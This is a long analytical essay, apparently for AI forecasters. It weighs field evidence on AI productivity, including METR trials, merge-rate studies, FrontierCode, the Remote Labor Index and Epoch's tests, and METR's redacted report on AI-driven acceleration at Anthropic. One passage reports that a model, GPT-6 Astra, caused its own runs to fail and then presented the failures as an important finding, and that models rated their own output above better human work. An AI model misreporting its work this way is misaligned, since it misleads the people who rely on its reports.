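The best-known field measurement is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. It covered 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects, according to Dubach. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task, so the trial compared the same people with and without the tools.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

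The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so the result is now out of date. Its size was also uncertain from the start. The trial was small, the confidence interval nearly reached zero, and the result became well known partly because it surprised people. Published effects tend to be too large under these conditions.

The developers' misjudgement may be of more lasting interest. They thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Forecasters should therefore discount other self-reported speed-ups, including those of Anthropic's staff, although nobody knows whether people still misjudge their speed by as much.

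METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published estimates based on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

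A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each. The measured saving is 21% if all ten tasks enter the trial, but only 4% if the developer holds back the two that AI speeds up most.

Other problems probably biased the estimates in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short. Developers who ran AI agents often did unrelated work while they waited, which made task times hard to measure. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away some of the people who would miss AI most.

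METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The bias should grow as AI improves, since more people will refuse to work without it and participants will hold back more of their tasks. A series of such trials could then show little change while the real benefit rose quickly.

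The refusals are some evidence that AI helps, but not very strong evidence, because one developer who was invited back explained, "I really like using AI!", and the developers in the first trial believed the tools were helping them when the tools were slowing them down.

Press coverage added another filter. VibeCodeHQ's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reported that the follow-up "never happened", although METR had collected data from 57 developers. The same article reproduces a later METR chart in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. Dividing these estimates by 1.5, the earlier overestimate, would leave a gain of roughly 10% to 40%. This is only a rough guide, because the earlier overestimate was of speed rather than value and came from a different group of people.

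A better trial is hard to design. If METR gave everyone the same fixed tasks, developers could not hold any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. If it assigned each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, even more of them might refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

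METR had more success with a different question, whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which proposed changes to merge into an open-source project. They came from three projects and reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, which addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose automated tests have serious faults. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

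The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

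Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human developers usually get. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of these problems and does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

Benchmark scores rose faster than maintainers' approval by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. That is too uncertain to show that tests increasingly overstated progress. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality, which automated tests barely measure.

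The study covers five models, the newest from September 2025, and mostly small repairs. The human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average. A forecaster who took a 60% score to mean that a model of that period could acceptably fix 60% of real bugs should have lowered that estimate to about 30%.

FrontierCode applies a similar standard to newer models and larger tasks. Its developer, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. In June, Lu, Pan and colleagues argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that coding models should now have to meet a project's quality standards as well as pass its tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the scoring. Maintainers write a list of criteria for each task, such as following the project's conventions and not breaking existing features. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points,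 and the result is an average over five attempts.

The score therefore differs from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, which is reported separately as a pass rate. Epoch also uses each model's best result across reasoning settings, so luck raises the scores slightly. Epoch's rating for the benchmark itself is "Not enough info".

In October, Cognition replaced version 1.1 with a harder version. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the maintainers' own solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1. The tasks also come from more projects and include security fixes and performance improvements. All six models that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version.

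| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was less than 8 points on the old version and almost 22 points on the new one. Some developers may have trained for tasks like the old ones and lost part of that advantage when the tasks changed. The new tasks were also larger, and may have exposed differences in ability that the smaller ones had hidden. Either way, someone who read the old scores as a measure of production-quality coding would have thought that four of the models were much closer to the leaders than they were.

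In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best score in Anthropic's own comparison and 3.6 points above the highest score at the benchmark's launch a month earlier. One month and one developer's chosen comparison are too little to establish a trend. Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't establish one either, because Cognition tends to raise the standard between versions.

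### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

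*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported its first results in October 2025, when the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Luck cannot explain a rise from six projects to 39, but part of it probably came from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions that the evaluators gave the newer models stronger scaffolding. The success rate doubled about every three months, faster than METR's time horizon. That pace can't last long, because three more doublings would take the rate past 100%.

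These projects are closer to real work than most benchmarks, but they still leave much of it out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean AI could automate a whole profession.

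The standard for success matters at least as much as the choice of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output from workers who knew the tasks. AI did a "minimally sufficient" job on roughly 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without editing, according to MIT Sloan. That is several times the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The results are compatible because doing a passable job on a written task is much easier than matching a professional on a complete project, which often includes drawings, sound or video.

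The MIT study also found that success fell by only six to seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. By contrast, under METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on only about 17% of tasks ten times as long. Long software tasks may need more steps to go right than long writing tasks, or the MIT study's raters may have been more forgiving. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a time horizon measured on software describes other jobs.

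### Epoch's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested whether AI could do his job. It failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In a larger test in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

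*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models by the share of the criteria for human work that their output met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

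*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who relied on the index would have thought them about equally useful.

Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also rated their own output above better human work. If this bias is common, benchmarks that use AI models as judges may score AI too highly.

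A model that completes no task to the required standard may still be quite close to automating some of them. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 about once in 5,000 attempts. At 82% per criterion, it would succeed about 2% of the time, and at 97%, about 54%. Real criteria are not independent, so the change would be less abrupt. Still, a model can improve for a long time without being able to take over any task, and then become able to take over many within a short period.

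Two features of the test make AI look worse than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing it has the same effect as building a benchmark from questions that models have failed. With that task included at full marks, the leading October score would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and the model would have met the standard on one task out of 12. Epoch's standard also requires a draft to meet 100% of the criteria, which a human employee's first draft might not do either. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their projects had already accepted.

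The test partly makes up for this because Epoch designs benchmarks for a living and had no product to sell with the result. Its staff also know what good work on these tasks looks like, whereas an outside grader may miss a misleading chart or a pointless experiment. But 11 tasks at one small research organisation cannot represent office work in general.

### Publication bias in productivity studies

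The average measured effect of generative AI on workers' productivity depends on which studies one includes. In a well-known 2024 calculation, the economist Daron Acemoglu averaged two prominent studies to get a 27% saving in labour costs on the tasks where people use AI. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of those tasks, so he estimated a saving of about 15% in their total cost.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, a 2025 meta-analysis, used more than 1,000 estimates from 45 studies. Its preferred estimate, which controls for possible publication bias, was an average gain of 17%. Using 17% instead of 27% in Acemoglu's calculation would reduce the saving in the tasks' total cost from about 15% to about 10%. Publication bias may not explain all of the difference between 27% and 17%, because the 45 studies also covered a wider range of tasks and workers.

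The meta-analysis found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than quasi-experiments, which compare people who happened to get access to AI with people who did not. This could be another selection effect, because researchers who design an experiment choose the task and may well choose one that suits AI. Correcting for unpublished studies, as the selection models described earlier do, does not remove this bias, because every published experiment could have it.

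The corrected gain is still well above zero, so selective publication probably does not explain the whole effect. But the gain is averaged across tools that are now old, and a modest gain from a 2024 chatbot is almost equally likely whether AGI is near or far.

### Official productivity statistics

Developers cannot choose what goes into national statistics, and researchers cannot leave disappointing quarters unpublished. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy as a whole, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence that it was.

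These figures rule out a large and general jump in productivity so far, but a smaller one would easily go unnoticed. If AI made people 17% more productive on a tenth of all work, total output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in investment, demand and the mix of jobs can hide.

Productivity statistics also lag. Companies have to adopt a new model and change how people work before output rises, and the strongest models of late 2026 are only a few months old. A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of no productivity boom by now at 80% if AGI is near and 95% if it is far. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, which lowers a 10% forecast that AGI is near to between 8% and 9%. Flat statistics are therefore weak evidence against near AGI, and far from proof that AI progress is an illusion.

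The Stanford lab's occupational data may show an effect sooner. In these data, employment trends correlate with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to assist workers. The correlation is worth watching, but it doesn't by itself show that AI caused the changes in employment.

### The size of the gap and the age of the evidence

The gap between test results and real work varies by task. For small software repairs in 2025, it was about a factor of two. It was far larger for complete freelance projects, where the best agent still failed more than 80% of them in mid-2026. As late as November, Epoch's staff could not hand over to AI any of the tasks in their test. The gap is smallest where tests most resemble the job, so a forecast of automated coding needs a smaller discount than a forecast of AI that can do virtually all intellectual work.

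Performance in real work is improving. The Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in eight months, and Epoch's best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though those two scores are comparable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. It is harder to tell whether the gap between real work and test scores is closing. METR's merge study provides weak evidence that it was widening up to late 2025. Since then, the leading models have come close to full marks on SWE-bench Verified. Their test scores can barely rise further, so any improvement in mergeable code will narrow the gap on that benchmark.

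People who expect AGI soon often reply that field studies are out of date by the time they appear. This is largely true of METR's. The merge study came out in March 2026, about six months after the release of the newest model it tested. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the best models by then had a horizon about 2.6 times as long as that model's, and by December 2026 it would be roughly ten times as long. Old results also still circulate. On 8 November a reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues gave 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index, less than a sixth of what Fable 5 had scored months earlier. Forecasters can avoid treating old results as current by dating each result by the newest model in the study.

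Dismissing every disappointing study as out of date would mean that no field evidence could ever count against a short timeline. That reply also doesn't apply to Epoch's November test, which used the leading models of that month and found none that could replace a member of staff on any of the tasks.

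## A forecast built on partly redacted evidence

In November 2026, Epoch found no model that could take over any of its test tasks. That same month, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for AGI sharply earlier. Their biggest reason was a report on one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so forecasters had to decide how far to trust a conclusion they couldn't check.

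### What METR measured

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded.

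METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for this are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that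 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone were consistent with steady progress apart from one jump when Mythos arrived. Adding the unreleased internal models made that account much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. In this case, the hidden evidence showed faster progress than the public record.

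METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

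### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

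The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the index scores behind the claim that progress has roughly doubled and can fit their own trend lines to them, but they can't see METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

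METR's right to describe the redactions is a safeguard, because Anthropic could not remove evidence and leave readers thinking they had all of it. But METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The change shows how much control the company had, though it is not a sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question.

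A UK House of Commons committee has tried to get the full text. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, gave Anthropic until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. She said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that her reasons for refusing were grounds for not publishing the material but not for withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

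Committee members probably could not redo METR's analysis, but they could ask another expert whether the missing evidence supports the 80% figure. The expert's answer would be more useful to a forecaster than another statement that Anthropic agrees with the figure.

### The August wording

Anthropic had already estimated in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had also become less confident in this estimate, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for further gains to show up in the results.

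METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

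The public wording was not false, but a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. The factor of 2 was also sensitive for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

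### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published the forecast that put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They also predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

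They combined METR's two estimates into a single AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. That acceleration was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then forecast the new milestone in several ways:

| Method | Main input | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
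|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth of "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff productivity | Self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | The index, with or without self-reports | July or December 2027 |
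| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | METR's assessment | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the inputs are Anthropic's data, its employees' opinions, or METR's interpretation of the two. If Anthropic's recent progress has a temporary cause, several of the methods will be wrong together. The earliest date moved later when the forecasters required the simulations to also match a 1.2-times acceleration in May.

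A larger problem is that the last method treats 1.7 as known, when METR's estimate was very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster had expected an acceleration of about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected for the year. Suppose also that the forecaster had put the chance of 1.7 or more at 4%, as in Kokotajlo's model. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval and the uncertainties are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster's best estimate should rise only to about 1.3. If the forecaster had instead put the chance of 1.7 or more at 19%, the estimate should rise to about 1.5.

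These lower figures depend on taking the original forecasts seriously, which Mowshowitz thinks would be a mistake. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He made only a minor update and told anyone making a major one that their earlier estimates had probably been wrong. His criticism is fair as far as it concerns Anthropic's published estimate, because a forecaster who had missed that estimate should have started with a higher expectation and been less surprised by METR.

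### Cotra's calculation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text. On her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet".

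Cotra argued that if AI doubles the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (These numbers follow if better methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress.) She used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
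2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes a growing speed-up, and after several months it may have to be about 10 times.

She noted that this was close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff reported. She wrote that if the acceleration keeps feeding itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

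The match with the staff's figure is weak support. That figure came from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate is so uncertain that a poll result of 5 or 20 could have seemed consistent with it. The estimate also depends heavily on the first number. If AI has increased the overall pace by only 1.3 times, the first two steps give a speed-up in labour of 2.1 to 2.6 times.

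Earlier estimates of the same quantity varied widely. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

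In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said its author would radically shorten his timelines if AI was as useful to the staff as working four hours for every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. He considered that very unlikely at the time. Publicly committing to a standard in advance stops a forecaster from raising it later. But this standard concerned the true speed-up, so neither a poll nor a calculation that starts from METR's uncertain estimate is enough to show that it has been met.

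### Other explanations for the faster progress

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a discussion thread that began in 2024), proposed that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) that OpenAI got about a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar change until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which were not good enough at the time to cause it.

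This explanation fits the public scores well and is consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors played a role in late 2025. METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main cause a year later. That should count as some evidence against the explanation, but readers can't tell whether METR considered it or how METR ruled it out.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, also fitted the scores well. dprkay guessed that the acceleration had been about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report had mentioned hiring as a factor, and one called it the biggest. Another said that their favoured interpretation was a non-AI factor, but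 Anthropic had redacted its name.

None of these alternatives shows that METR was wrong, but they make it easier to see how the index could have risen this fast even if a Superhuman AI Researcher is still many years away, so they lower the likelihood ratio.

### What the other companies disclosed

Google DeepMind published a much less dramatic account of its progress in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

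By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His statement and the October report may describe different periods or different kinds of help. The October report deserves more weight in a forecast because it came with measurements.

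In November, OpenAI disclosed a different measure, the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

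gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president had described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Simple arithmetic shows that this could explain the whole change. Suppose the loss fell steadily for two years and then stayed flat for two. The average of 0.022 a year would then hide a normal pace of 0.044. Nine months of normal progress plus the two lost years would lower the loss by 0.121, and nine months at the new rate lowers it by 0.117. The real stall was probably less complete than that, but a catch-up could clearly account for much of the acceleration.

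A forecaster who follows loss will also get a different picture from one who follows capability scores. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and noted that loss leaves out everything models learn in that later stage of training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

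OpenAI's loss record is therefore weak evidence of a general acceleration. It would be stronger evidence if the loss kept falling this fast after any catch-up had ended.

### The direction of each filter

The choice of company probably exaggerates the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors like fast progress, so a company whose progress had stalled would have had less reason to invite anyone. If, in an extreme case, four companies had all sped up equally and only the one with the highest measured figure had come forward, luck would have raised the index estimate from about 1.6 to 1.9.

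Anthropic also had reasons to look slower. Its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and crossing its own threshold would invite scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives public accountability as the company's reason for granting such access. The milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, needs to appear at only one company, so the fastest company is the right one to study, provided its apparent lead isn't just luck.

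The redactions don't seem to bias the evidence in a clear direction. Anthropic wanted to hide what might help competitors, and a method that works very well would help them more than one that fails, which suggests that the missing evidence mostly supports METR's conclusion. But Anthropic also removed at least one non-AI explanation and the details of bottlenecks, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions mainly make the 80% figure depend on METR's judgement, so a forecaster should give the figure less weight without adjusting it up or down.

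Staff self-reports push the estimate up. People have overestimated AI speedups by a factor of 1.5 before, and dividing the 12-times figure by 1.5 gives 8. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results. That survey supported a claim that risk was low, so poor survey evidence can favour either side. METR's main estimate relied little on self-reports, but some of the dates in the AI Futures Project's table depend heavily on them.

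The choice of measure matters most. Anthropic's index covers well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning works best, so it probably overstates the acceleration in research as a whole. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may also tune its models more closely to its internal tests than to Epoch's. Saturation makes the acceleration look smaller, because it hides further gains.

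Later in November, METR tried tasks that required more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be better than top humans at this sort of work, so we can't simply extrapolate from the doubling on well-specified tasks to that milestone.

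### How far to move

Just before METR's assessment, a hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028. If the milestone is that close, AI should already be speeding up research a great deal, and a careful evaluator would probably notice, so the forecaster puts the chance of a report like METR's at 60%. If the milestone is further away, the forecaster puts that chance at 15%, because late reasoning training, a one-off jump from a larger model, or noise in the index could still lead to such a report. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the forecast from 20% to 50%.

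That is the high end. A doubtful reader might raise the 15% to 25%, because nobody outside can check METR's reasons for attributing the change to AI. The ratio then falls to 2.4, and the forecast rises only to about 38%. The evidence is weaker still if any of four companies could have invited an outside review after a good year, and those that had no good year would have stayed quiet. The chance of seeing at least one such report is then 97% if the milestone is near and 68% if it is far, so the ratio is about 1.4 and the forecast rises to 26%.

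The last assumption is too harsh, because the companies' progress is related and DeepMind did publish an unimpressive result. DeepMind's report and OpenAI's loss record roughly cancel out, since both are weak evidence and point in opposite directions. It seems reasonable for someone who began at 20% to move to 35–40%, which is a large update for a single report.

The reactions to METR's assessment should add almost no further evidence. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, and neither a news story nor another forecaster's new date is a separate measurement. Someone who counted METR's report, Cotra's essay and the AI Futures Project's update as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise their probability from 20% to 94%.

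The AI Futures Project's conclusion that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 requires a higher starting probability. With ratios from 1.4 to 4, someone who began at 40% would end between 49% and 73%. Kokotajlo had given 50% to the whole period before 2029, so he was probably below 40% for the period before 2028, and his colleagues were lower still. They used other evidence too, but if they relied mostly on METR's report, they seem to have raised their forecasts somewhat too much.

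The next few Anthropic models should help distinguish between the two explanations. dprkay puts the current trend at about 29 index points a year. If late reasoning training caused the acceleration, the index should keep rising at about that rate or slow down. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the index should rise faster with each generation, as long as the tests are still hard enough to measure the improvement. Before Anthropic decides which scores to publish, a forecaster can write down how far each result would move the forecast.
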